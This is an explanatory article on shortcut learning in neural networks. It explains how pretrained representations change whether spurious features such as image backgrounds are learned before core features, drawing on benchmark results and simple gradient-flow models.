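# How pretrained representations change whether shortcuts are learned first

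## What does it mean for a shortcut to be learned first?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a property that accompanies the right answer in most of the training data but does not define it. For example, an image classifier trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts may learn to tell grass from sand. Such a classifier does well on ordinary photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. Researchers who train neural networks from random weights often find that predictions depend on the easier property early in training and on the property that defines the task only later, if at all. Several methods for making models more robust rely on that order. But most networks now start from weights trained on other, broader data, and those weights may already separate cows from camels, grass from sand, or both. Whether the shortcut is still learned first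 depends on the starting weights and on how "first" is defined.

### Birds and backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset used in much of this research. Each image shows a bird cut from a photograph and pasted onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify the bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds.

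The bird is the core feature, the property of the input that defines the correct label in every image. The background is the shortcut, which the literature also calls the spurious feature: it agrees with the label on most training images but does not define it. A group consists of all images that share one class and one value of the shortcut, so Waterbirds has four. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list their sizes in the training set:

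| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Images on which bird and background agree are majority examples. The other 240 are minority examples. We write p for the share of training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. Here p is 4,555 out of 4,795, or 95%.

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly but get every minority example wrong. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) uses this kind of predictor as a reference point, with an accuracy of 1 on majority examples and 0 on minority examples. Average accuracy hides the failure on minority examples, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy a model reaches on any group.

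Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the training set, without any safeguard for small groups such as the 56 waterbirds on land, which make up little more than 1% of the examples. Using ERM, Sagawa and colleagues reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds test images, with groups weighted by their share of the training set, but 60.0% on the worst group.

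### Three more benchmarks

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the shortcut. Blond men are the smallest group, with only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as a religion, race or gender. If all identities count as one shortcut, the smallest group is toxic comments that mention no identity, with 12,731 comments. Some papers instead treat eight identities separately, which gives 16 overlapping groups, so worst-group figures from the two setups are not comparable.

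Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which is common in contradictions. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first.

CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI are much less clear-cut than Waterbirds. If agreement means that blond goes with female, toxic with a mention of an identity, and contradiction with a negation, then p is about 55% for CelebA, 62% for CivilComments and 70% for MultiNLI, based on the group sizes. Under that definition, the largest group in CelebA, 71,629 women who are not blond, counts as a "minority". Gender is a shortcut on CelebA because 94% of the blond class is female, and the minority examples that people worry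 about in practice are the blond men.

### Where the weights come from

Pretraining is training a network on a large and varied dataset, and fine-tuning is then continuing to train it on data from the task of interest, usually updating all layers. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes this sequence as increasingly common since the rise of foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that others adapt.

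A network turns each input, layer by layer, into a vector of numbers called the representation (2,048 numbers in ResNet-50, a common image network). Its last layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class. Freezing the features means keeping the representation as pretraining left it and training only the last layer's weights, which takes less computation than training the whole network.

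On the four benchmarks nearly everybody pretrains. The usual choices are a ResNet-50 with weights from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a text model pretrained on books and the English Wikipedia, for CivilComments and MultiNLI. So when a paper reports what "standard training" does on Waterbirds, it is normally reporting on a pretrained network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran the comparison that shows how much this matters. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

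| Starting weights and training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, standard training | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet weights, standard fine-tuning | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Frozen ImageNet features, last layer fitted on group-balanced data | 88.7% | 73.1% |

A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds gets a result close to that of the background-only classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, which has fewer than 5,000 images, too few to learn good features for birds. On CelebA, which is more than thirty times as large, pretraining adds only seven points. The last layer in the frozen row was trained on data with equal numbers from every group, so that row isn't directly comparable with the others, but it does show that a simple classifier can get a lot of information about birds from ImageNet features. A claim about what networks learn first on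 Waterbirds could be true of one row of this table and false of another, so we need to specify which row each claim refers to.

### Three ways to measure the order

Learning order here means the order in which the core feature and the shortcut come to drive the model's predictions during training on the task. Researchers measure it in three ways, which do not always give the same result.

The simplest way to tell whether a shortcut is learned first is to record accuracy by group after each epoch (one pass through the training data). Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for one epoch and found 93.8% average accuracy on test images and 6.7% on the worst group. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% and 0%, so at that point the predictions tracked the background. After 300 epochs, the network labelled every training image correctly, including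 minority examples, but worst-group accuracy on test images had only reached 60.0%. Some of the late success on minority training examples was therefore memorization, so group accuracy is more reliable when measured on images outside the training set.

Even then, a network with low worst-group accuracy may already have learned more than the shortcut. On CelebA, the same procedure gave 94.6% accuracy on average and 25.0% on the worst group after one epoch. The network must already have been using hair, because a classifier that used only gender could get at most about 87% of the test images right. Most women in the dataset are not blond either, so such a classifier would do best by calling everybody non-blond. The amount of training in an epoch also differs between datasets. With batches of 128 images, one epoch takes 38 weight updates on Waterbirds and about 1,270 on CelebA.

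A second approach compares the predictions directly with each feature, on data in which the groups are balanced. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) codes the prediction and both features as +1 or −1, then averages the product of the prediction and each feature. The result is 1 if the predictions always match the feature and 0 if they match it half the time. The groups must be balanced because bird and background usually coincide in the skewed Waterbirds training set, so the background-only classifier would show a correlation of 2p − 1 = 0.9 with the bird there. On balanced data it shows 0 with the bird and 1 with the background.

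For two classes and a two-valued shortcut, these correlations contain the same information as group accuracy on balanced data. Let a be the accuracy on majority examples and b the accuracy on minority examples. Then

correlation with the core feature = a + b − 1

correlation with the shortcut = a − b

A model with a = 95% and b = 25% has a correlation of 0.20 with the core feature and 0.70 with the shortcut. The core feature overtakes the shortcut exactly when b passes 50%, so we can say the shortcut comes first for as long as the model is wrong on most minority examples. But Qiu and colleagues constructed tasks in which both features rise together from early on, and in such cases there may be no clear answer to which was learned first.

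Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, used a variant of this comparison. While training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they fed it the bird without the background and the background without the bird, and recorded the average score for the correct class. The scores from backgrounds alone settled much faster than those from birds alone. They measured this only on landbirds over land, the largest majority group. Still, feeding in the parts separately is reasonable on this dataset, because Kirichenko and colleagues had found that a trained network's score for a whole Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the two parts.

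The remaining method, decoding, examines the network's representation rather than its predictions. After a given epoch, the researcher freezes the network, computes its representations of a few thousand group-balanced examples, and fits a new linear classifier to predict the core feature from them. The classifier's accuracy on other examples shows how much of the feature a linear classifier can recover. The same procedure works for the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues repeat it after every epoch, using up to 2,000 examples to fit the classifier and an equal number to test it.

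### A feature can be decodable and unused

The core feature can often be decoded from a network's representation long before the network's predictions reflect it. In the Waterbirds results above, a decoder trained on frozen ImageNet features reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy before the network had been trained on Waterbirds at all. After one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, a network of the same design reached only 6.7%. The two figures come from different experiments, and the decoder was trained on balanced data, but procedural differences are unlikely to explain an 82-point gap. The representation contained information about the bird from the start, but the last layer gave more weight to the background.

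Even without pretraining, a network can encode a core feature that it doesn't use in its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on coloured handwritten digits, with the digit as the core feature and the colour as the shortcut. With the correlation between colour and digit at p = 99.5%, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Refitting only the last layer on balanced data raised it to 80.4%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on data with no link between colour and digit. Qiu and colleagues found that refitting the last layer helps most early in training, when the gap between what can be decoded from the network and what it uses is greatest.

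A feature's availability (some papers say extractability) is how easily it can be read out of a representation, and it determines how fast training can put the feature to use. Features differ in availability even in an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) fitted linear decoders to image networks with random weights and could decode an object's colour perfectly, and its shape and texture well above chance. When they then trained networks on images in which two of these properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training, colour over shape and shape over texture.

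High decoding accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, though. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used images with an easy digit in the top half, as the shortcut, and a harder picture in the bottom half, as the core feature. They trained a network on the top halves alone and then decoded the bottom halves from it. The decoder was still about 92% accurate for two of the three picture types. The same accuracy from a network trained on the full task would therefore not have been evidence that this training had taught it the core feature. Unused features also can't always be decoded reliably. When Hermann and Lampinen made the harder feature a nonlinear combination of inputs, they could decode it reliably only from networks that were already using it.

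Robust training methods differ in which of these facts they depend on. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) infers groups from errors by treating the mistakes of a briefly trained identification model as likely minority examples. This works only if the shortcut is driving that model's predictions when training stops. Last-layer retraining, best known from Deep Feature Reweighting (Kirichenko and colleagues), needs the core feature to be decodable at the end of training. The order of learning would matter to it only if learning the shortcut first kept the core feature from developing.

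## Why do networks trained from scratch usually learn the shortcut first?

The usual order is visible in the training loss. *Learning from Failure* (2020) reports that when a shortcut is easier than the task, the loss on majority examples falls quickly towards zero while the loss on minority examples rises. The minority loss starts to fall only once the majority loss is close to zero. We would expect the minority loss to rise if the network is growing more confident in the shortcut. When the shortcut was no easier than the task, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found the same order on coloured digits, where the network learned the colour rapidly and the digit came to dominate only later.

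Saying that networks learn the easy feature first explains little unless "easy" means something more than "learned first". Two papers define "easy" independently of learning order by replacing birds and backgrounds with functions of bits. LaBonte and Muthukumar use λ for the share of minority examples, but Qiu and colleagues use it for the share of majority examples, so here p stands for the majority share in both papers.

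### One bit against two

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, published in June 2026, an input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on the core feature, which is whether the first two numbers differ (their exclusive or, XOR). The third number is the shortcut, and it agrees with the label on a share p of examples. The other d − 3 numbers are noise.

Neither of the two XOR bits is correlated with the label on its own, so no linear classifier can learn XOR from them, and the network has to combine them nonlinearly. A single weight on the third number, the shortcut, is enough to classify a fraction p of the examples correctly.

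The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies each neuron's output by a second-layer weight and averages the results. Training updates both layers together by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Every batch contains fresh examples, so the network can't memorize a fixed training set.

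In some neurons, the random starting weight on the shortcut has the opposite sign to the second-layer weight. During a very short phase at the start of training, the gradient pushes these shortcut weights through zero, so the two signs match in every neuron.

The shortcut weight then grows exponentially, because each step increases it in proportion to its current size. The weights on the XOR bits can also grow exponentially at this stage, but from a much smaller base, because the part of each update that doesn't depend on the weight's current size is smaller for XOR by a factor of roughly √d. After about log log d / η steps, where η is the learning rate, the network's predictions match the shortcut on nearly all inputs.

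The rest of training, which is most of it, gives XOR little chance to catch up. The shortcut weight grows more slowly, since the network already fits the majority examples well and they produce little gradient, but XOR learning slows down even more. A neuron can learn XOR only from inputs on which its weighted sum is so close to zero that the two XOR bits determine whether it switches on. Once the shortcut weight is large, the shortcut determines this on almost every input, and the gradient towards XOR becomes exponentially small.

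The resulting theorem covers all of training. As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on majority examples and to 0 on minority examples, with probability tending to 1. The theorem holds for about as many examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut, so a lack of data does not explain the failure on minority examples.

The theorem assumes a correlation strong enough that the minority share, 1 − p, shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. That bound falls slowly, from about 0.14 for a thousand inputs to 0.07 for a million, but a dataset family with a fixed 5% of minority examples would eventually violate the condition. LaBonte and Muthukumar need the condition only for the long final phase. Their analysis of the early phases holds for any fixed p above one half. So in this model the network learns the shortcut first under weak conditions,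 and the strong condition is needed to show that the shortcut stays ahead.

### When minority examples keep a fixed share

If p stays fixed, the shortcut weight can't grow indefinitely, because its growth rate is proportional to p minus the network's confidence in the shortcut. When that confidence exceeds p, the mistakes on minority examples outweigh the gains on majority examples and the weight begins to shrink, which weakens the suppression of XOR.

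LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with 100 inputs and 10 neurons. XOR stayed suppressed at a minority share of 0.1, but with a large enough share, several neurons learned it at around step 500, and a wider network eventually reached perfect accuracy on both majority and minority examples. Some neurons kept responding to the shortcut while others specialized in XOR, and more specialized in XOR as the minority share rose.

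They describe this evidence as preliminary. It consists of simulations and a calculation for a single idealized neuron. In the calculation, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate 2p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)). This rate is 0.28 for p = 0.95 and 0.09 for p = 0.99, so XOR takes roughly three times as long to overtake the shortcut when p = 0.99. I would treat the calculation as a rough guide to timing, because it puts both features in one neuron, whereas the simulated networks divided them between neurons. There is still no proof for a whole network with fixed p, and the theorem itself covers only two-layer networks with binary inputs and a single shortcut.

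### Why the simpler function has the larger gradient

Qiu and colleagues let the complexity of both features vary. In their main theoretical case, each feature is a parity function, the product of k bits that are each +1 or −1. XOR is a parity of two bits, up to a change of sign. Flipping any one bit flips the product, so a network that has found only some of the bits can't predict the parity better than chance.

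We can see why shorter parities come first from the gradient before the first update. A neuron whose starting weights are all equal computes a majority vote, switching on when most of the n inputs are +1. The gradient for each weight depends on the label times that weight's input, averaged over the examples that switch the neuron on. If the label is a parity of k bits and the input is one of them, multiplying the two cancels that bit and leaves the product of the other k − 1.

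The gradient therefore measures how strongly a majority vote correlates with a product of k − 1 of its votes. The outcome of a large vote correlates weakly with any single vote, and far more weakly with a product of several. Each extra bit costs a factor of about √n. For a shortcut of s bits and a core feature of c bits, the ratio of the initial gradients is therefore roughly

(2p − 1) × n^((c − s)/2)

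if we ignore constants. The factor 2p − 1 is there because the shortcut agrees with the label on a share p of examples and disagrees on the rest. With a two-bit shortcut, a four-bit core feature and p = 0.95, the ratio is about 0.9n. The shortcut's advantage grows exponentially with the difference in complexity, while a weaker correlation reduces it only in proportion.

How early a network learns a shortcut depends on the shortcut's strength (the size of its contribution to the input) and noise, as well as its complexity. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analysed the effects of strength and noise in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. Early in training, a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model, and the shortcut's effect on the output grows with the square of its strength multiplied by how much more often it appears in one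 class than in the other. If the shortcut's noise-to-strength ratio is also much lower than the core feature's, the output on majority examples soon depends almost entirely on the shortcut.

### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

Qiu and colleagues show that learning the shortcut reduces the gradient that the core feature receives afterwards. This delays the core feature by more than the time the shortcut takes to learn. They assume that one part of the network has already learned the shortcut as well as possible, while the rest still outputs roughly zero.

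If the shortcut is right on a fraction p of examples, the shortcut part of the network does best by assigning probability p to the label the shortcut indicates, which means an output of size log(p/(1 − p)). The logistic loss weights each example's gradient by the probability the network gives to the wrong label. At this output, the weight is 1 − p on majority examples, where the shortcut is right, and p on minority examples, where it is wrong.

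Multiplying by the share of each type gives p(1 − p) for the majority examples and (1 − p)p for the minority examples. These are equal, so the two types pull equally hard. Their pulls towards the shortcut cancel, and their pulls towards the core feature add up to 2p(1 − p). Without any correlation, p would be 1/2 and the total would be 1/2. Dividing one by the other gives the slowdown factor:

2p(1 − p) ÷ 1/2 = 4p(1 − p)

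| p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature's gradient, relative to no correlation | 1 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

At p = 0.95, the value for Waterbirds, the core feature starts with 19% of the gradient it would otherwise have. The single-neuron calculation by LaBonte and Muthukumar contains the same term, 2p(1 − p). The shortcut's simplicity determines how early the reduction begins but does not affect this factor. The factor applies only when the core feature starts to emerge, and the slowdown becomes milder as the network grows more confident in that feature.

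The experiments broadly match this. Qiu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 100 neurons and counted the epochs until the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. The number changed little until p reached about 0.8, then rose sharply. Even shortcuts almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. But with unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at p = 0.99. They also kept the shortcut when p was high, whereas at about 0.6 it partly faded from the representation. As in the XOR simulations, separate groups of neurons carried the two features, which matters for last-layer retraining.

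With a limited dataset, the delay can become permanent, and many of the parity networks ended with a low core correlation. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer another reason why the amount of data matters. They treat learning as compression, in which a complex rule takes longer to describe but leaves fewer errors to record. More examples increase the space saved on recording errors without lengthening the rule, so their theory predicts a switch from simple shortcuts to more complex features once the dataset is large enough. Networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark.

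### When the shortcut does not come first

In all of these arguments, the shortcut is learned first because it is simpler or stronger than the core feature. Without that advantage, a network can learn to use the core feature instead. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 image networks on pairs of stacked pictures, with the shortcut on top and the core feature below. Both features predicted the label perfectly. When the core task was to tell coats from dresses and the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1, accuracy fell to 51% after the researchers blanked out the top picture. When the shortcut was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than the clothes, accuracy with the top picture blanked out was 99%. These results are for fully trained networks, so they don't establish which feature was learned first, but they show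 that a perfect correlation isn't enough to make a network use a shortcut.

The order also depends on the training algorithm. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that gave away the class. Under SGD, the network relied on the core feature, the digit, for a long time before it began to use the pixel. Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of an update across directions, led the network to pick up both features together and rely more on the pixel in the end. With a brighter pixel, SGD favoured the pixel, so Muon became the better choice. Batch size can matter too. Li and colleagues found that networks relied less on the shortcut when trained with smaller batches.

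Qiu and colleagues found tasks on which networks learned the shortcut and core features together, and this is the counterexample that matters most for robust training methods. One task uses staircase functions, where the label is the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …. Unlike in a parity, the first bit alone helps to predict the label, and each term the network learns makes the next one easier to find. A network can therefore make progress on a long core staircase before it has finished learning a shorter one that serves as the shortcut. These networks started from random weights, so even without pretraining, networks don't always learn the shortcut first.

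Qiu and colleagues tested what this means for two group inference methods, Just Train Twice and Yang and colleagues' SPARE, which clusters the network's early outputs. The first test was a staircase task with a 10-bit shortcut, a 14-bit core feature and p = 0.9. The second was a stacked-picture task (Domino) with cats and dogs as the core feature, trucks and cars as the shortcut, and p = 0.95. After every epoch, they compared the inferred minority set with the true one by the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

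The methods recovered the minority examples well on the parity task, where the shortcut had a clear early lead. On the staircase and Domino tasks, the best score at any epoch stayed below 0.5, which means that fewer than two-thirds of the examples in an inferred set of the right size were real minority examples. Retraining with extra weight on the best inferred set gave worst-group accuracies of only 42% and 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had picked that set by comparing it with the true groups, which someone without group labels couldn't do.

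## How can pretrained features change the order?

Pretraining changes the representation from which training starts, but not the new dataset. Early in training, how fast a network learns to use a feature depends on the feature's availability multiplied by its predictiveness, which is how closely the feature correlates with the label in the training data. The dataset fixes the predictiveness, while pretraining sets the availability and can raise it for the core feature, the shortcut or both. We can work out the resulting order by hand in a model with two features.

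### Two frozen features

Suppose that the pretrained representation of an example consists of just two numbers. The label y is +1 or −1, and so is the shortcut s, which equals y with probability p. One number, a·y, carries the core feature, and the other, b·s, carries the shortcut. The constants a and b are the strengths of the two features in the representation. We freeze both numbers and train only a last layer with two weights, so the output is

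f = w₁·a·y + w₂·b·s

The weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared difference between f and y, averaged over the data. We reduce it by gradient flow, which is gradient descent in infinitely small steps.

At the start, the output is zero and the error on each example is simply y. Each weight grows at a rate equal to the average of the error times its feature. For the core feature this average is a. For the shortcut it is b(2p − 1), with the same factor 2p − 1 as in the parity tasks. After a short time t, the output is therefore about

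f ≈ t × [a²y + b²(2p − 1)s]

The strengths appear squared because a stronger feature both gives its weight a larger gradient and turns each unit of weight into more output. The availabilities here are therefore a² and b². The predictiveness is 1 for the core feature and 2p − 1 for the shortcut.

On a majority example, s equals y and both terms move the output towards the right label. On a minority example they work against each other, and the network gets the example wrong early in training exactly when

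b²(2p − 1) > a²

With p = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only 5.4% stronger than the core feature for this to happen. With p = 0.6, it needs to be more than 2.2 times as strong.

To follow the rest of training, let C = a·w₁ and S = b·w₂ be the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut to the output. Gradient flow gives

dC/dt = a²[1 − C − (2p − 1)S]

dS/dt = b²[(2p − 1)(1 − C) − S]

The margin of an example is the output times the label, which is positive when the prediction is right and reaches 1 when the fit is perfect. It equals C + S on majority examples and C − S on minority examples. Solving the equations for p = 0.95 and three pairs of strengths gives:

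| Strengths | a² | b²(2p − 1) | Majority margin at t = 1 | Minority margin at t = 1 | Minority examples wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, b = 1 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.61 | −0.49 | until t ≈ 36 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | never |
| a = 1, b = 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.03 | 0.93 | −0.19 | until t ≈ 2.4 |

With a = 0.3 and b = 1, the core feature is weak and the shortcut is learned first by a wide margin, as usually happens in training from scratch. If pretraining raises a to 1, the core feature is learned slightly before the shortcut. If it also raises b to 1.5, the shortcut is learned first again, even though the core feature is just as available as before. To predict the order, we therefore need to know how available the shortcut is, as well as whether the pretrained representation contains the core feature.

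### The core feature can be first while minority examples are last

The case a = b = 1 has a simple exact solution. Adding the two equations gives an equation for the majority margin alone, and subtracting them gives one for the minority margin:

majority margin = 1 − exp(−2pt) = 1 − exp(−1.9t)

minority margin = 1 − exp(−2(1 − p)t) = 1 − exp(−0.1t)

At t = 1 the majority margin is 0.85 and the minority margin is 0.10. The minority margin is positive from the start, so the network never gets a minority example wrong. But it learns those examples 19 times more slowly, which is the ratio of majority to minority examples, and their margin reaches 0.85 only at about t = 19. Here the minority examples lag far behind even though the core feature contributes more than the shortcut throughout training. None of them would appear among the network's errors, but their losses would still be noticeably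 high.

In all three cases, training ends with C = 1 and S = 0, but the path there depends more on the core feature's strength than on the shortcut's. With a = 1, raising b from 1 to 1.5 delays the minority margin from reaching 0.5 only slightly, from time 6.9 to 7.4. With b = 1, lowering a from 1 to 0.3 delays it to about 80. When a pretrained representation makes the shortcut very available, the network can therefore make early errors on minority examples, but it soon corrects them if the core feature is available too.

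### The same condition in wide networks

Fazla and Hashemi (June 2026) prove the same condition for very wide networks, including nonlinear ones. They use the neural tangent kernel approximation, under which a wide network trains as if its features were fixed, and assume that separate sets of weights handle the core feature and the shortcut. Their quantities βᶜ and βˢ measure how strongly learning the core feature and the shortcut, respectively, on one example changes the output on another. If βˢ(2p − 1) > βᶜ, then for some time after training starts, the expected margin is positive on majority examples and negative on minority examples. In the two-number representation, βᶜ is a² and βˢ is b², so the conditions are identical. Fazla and Hashemi use the logistic loss, which halves both starting speeds, so the comparison is unchanged.

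The squares are easy to leave out. In a numerical check on a linear model, Fazla and Hashemi use β for the strength itself but compare β_s(2p − 1) with β_c, without squaring β_s and β_c. At p = 0.95 this makes little difference, since the shortcut would have to be 1.11 times as strong instead of 1.05 times. At p = 0.6, it would have to be 5 times as strong instead of 2.2 times.

They also allow the strengths to vary between examples, which is more realistic, because some birds are half hidden and some backgrounds are nondescript. A minority example i then starts out on the wrong side if

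bᵢ × B > aᵢ × A

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the strengths of the core and shortcut features in that example, A is the average core strength in the dataset, and B is the average shortcut strength with minority examples counted as negative. Suppose A = 1 and B = 0.9, close to the balanced case above. The network classifies a minority example with aᵢ = bᵢ = 1 correctly from the start, but it initially misclassifies one with the same aᵢ and a more vivid background, bᵢ = 1.2. When pretraining makes the two features similar in strength, the early errors may include only some of the minority examples.

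Several shortcuts can also outweigh a core feature together when none does alone. Suppose a core feature and two shortcuts all have strength 1, and each shortcut agrees with the label on 95% of examples. Each shortcut then contributes 0.9 (0.95 − 0.05), which is less than the core feature's 1. Together they contribute 1.8, so they outweigh the core feature on examples where both point to the wrong label. A broad pretrained representation makes many incidental properties of an image available at once, so comparing the core feature with only one shortcut could underestimate their combined effect.

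### Availability against predictiveness in trained networks

To use the two-number model, we need to know how available each feature is, which we can estimate by decoding the feature from the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether availability could outweigh predictiveness. Their inputs were lists of 32 bits. One half contained an easy feature that a linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard feature that requires XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did.

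When the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the trained network already relied on it more than on the hard one. On the scale used above, the predictiveness was 0.6 for the easy feature and 0.8 for the hard one, so the easy feature would need to be at least a third more available to be learned first. It was indeed easier to decode than the hard feature before training.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated examples with a core value and a shortcut value and embedded both in a list of 100 numbers. They manipulated the shortcut's availability by multiplying its embedding by a constant. The sign of the core value matched the label 90% of the time. Both features were noisy and correlated with each other, so even the best possible classifier would sometimes use the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured only how much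 more a model relied on the shortcut than that classifier would.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on a shortcut than on a more accurate core feature, and deeper networks had a larger bias. In images, a feature's area had a similar effect. A ResNet-18 relied more on a large circle than on a small square, even when the circle's colour predicted the class less reliably than the square's.

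On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing patches or colour from the background. Each change improved accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted. They found that such manipulations also affected networks pretrained on ImageNet, so availability in the new images still matters after pretraining.

These experiments measure reliance after training rather than learning order. In a linear model with enough data, availability affects the order in which features are learned but not the final function. Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no bias towards available features is therefore consistent with the two-number model above, which is linear and whose learning order depends heavily on availability. Their theorem concerns the final function, and the two-number model's final function ignores the shortcut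 whatever a and b are.

According to their analysis, the bias remains at the end of training in a ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and separation between the classes. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85% of the time, the shortcut would need about 1.24 times the core feature's amplification for the network to be equally sensitive to both. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so I trust the proof for the direction of the bias but not its size.

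Pretraining can also make a feature less available. When Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks to classify objects by shape, texture or colour alone, the target property became easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other properties became harder to decode, though they could still be decoded. This was true even of properties that often accompanied the target, except at the highest correlation tested, where the two matched 90% of the time and the accompanying property became slightly easier to decode. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that this may be one reason the benefits of pretraining vary. If the pretraining task didn't require the core feature, a pretrained network could start with a worse representation of it than a randomly initialised one.

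### When fine-tuning changes the features too

So far the features have stayed fixed. Fine-tuning usually changes them as well, so availability shifts during training. Several theories from 2026 study this with two-layer linear networks, most of them with diagonal linear networks. In a diagonal network each input feature has its own path to the output, with one weight u in the first layer and one weight v in the second. The product u·v is the feature's overall weight. Under gradient flow,

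rate of change of u·v = (u² + v²) × (pull of the data on that feature)

The pull is the average of the error times the feature, as before. The factor u² + v² replaces a² from the frozen model, but it increases as the network learns the feature. A feature that pretraining has already built up therefore starts with an advantage that grows during training.

For a feature with u = v and a constant pull of 1, the overall weight grows as exp(2t). A weight that starts at 0.0001 reaches 0.5 at t = 4.3, while one that starts at 0.1 reaches it at t = 0.8. The pull on a shortcut with p = 0.95 is initially 0.9, so a shortcut that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.5 at t = 0.9, long before a core feature that starts at 0.0001. If pretraining has built up the core feature instead, the order reverses. This calculation ignores that the pulls weaken as the error shrinks, which would delay the later feature further.

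If both of a feature's weights are exactly zero, the formula gives no growth. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a more general two-layer linear network in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. In that network, features absent after pretraining stay absent, and later training can reduce the loss only by changing existing features. Mixing a small share of the later data into pretraining can be enough for the network to learn the missing features, because a feature with a strong enough effect on that data passes the threshold for learning even when the data are rare.

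Feng and colleagues also trained language models with 135 million parameters on general web text, then on music data, then on chemistry data. Including some of the music data in the first stage barely changed the loss on music right after the second stage, but those models forgot less about music during the third. That fits the idea that models with the same performance can use different features, although the researchers measured only losses, not the features themselves. Weights in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so for these networks "absent" is better read as "very slow to appear".

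### Reused or relearned?

Fine-tuning can keep the pretrained features or learn new ones, depending partly on how large the weights are in different layers. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) pretrain a diagonal network on one regression task and fine-tune it on another. Before fine-tuning, they keep the first-layer weights but reset the network's output to zero and give the second layer a new starting scale. This is similar to replacing the classification layer of a pretrained model.

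When many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, gradient flow picks the one with the smallest penalty, and Anguita and colleagues derive this penalty exactly. It has three extreme forms, in which βᵢ is the fine-tuned weight of feature i and πᵢ its pretrained weight:

| Penalty | Effect on features |
|---|---|
| Sum of βᵢ²/\|πᵢ\| | The network reuses pretrained features with little change |
| Sum of \|βᵢ\| | The network learns a small set of features afresh, whatever pretraining favoured |
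| Sum of βᵢ² | The network spreads weight over many features, whatever pretraining favoured |

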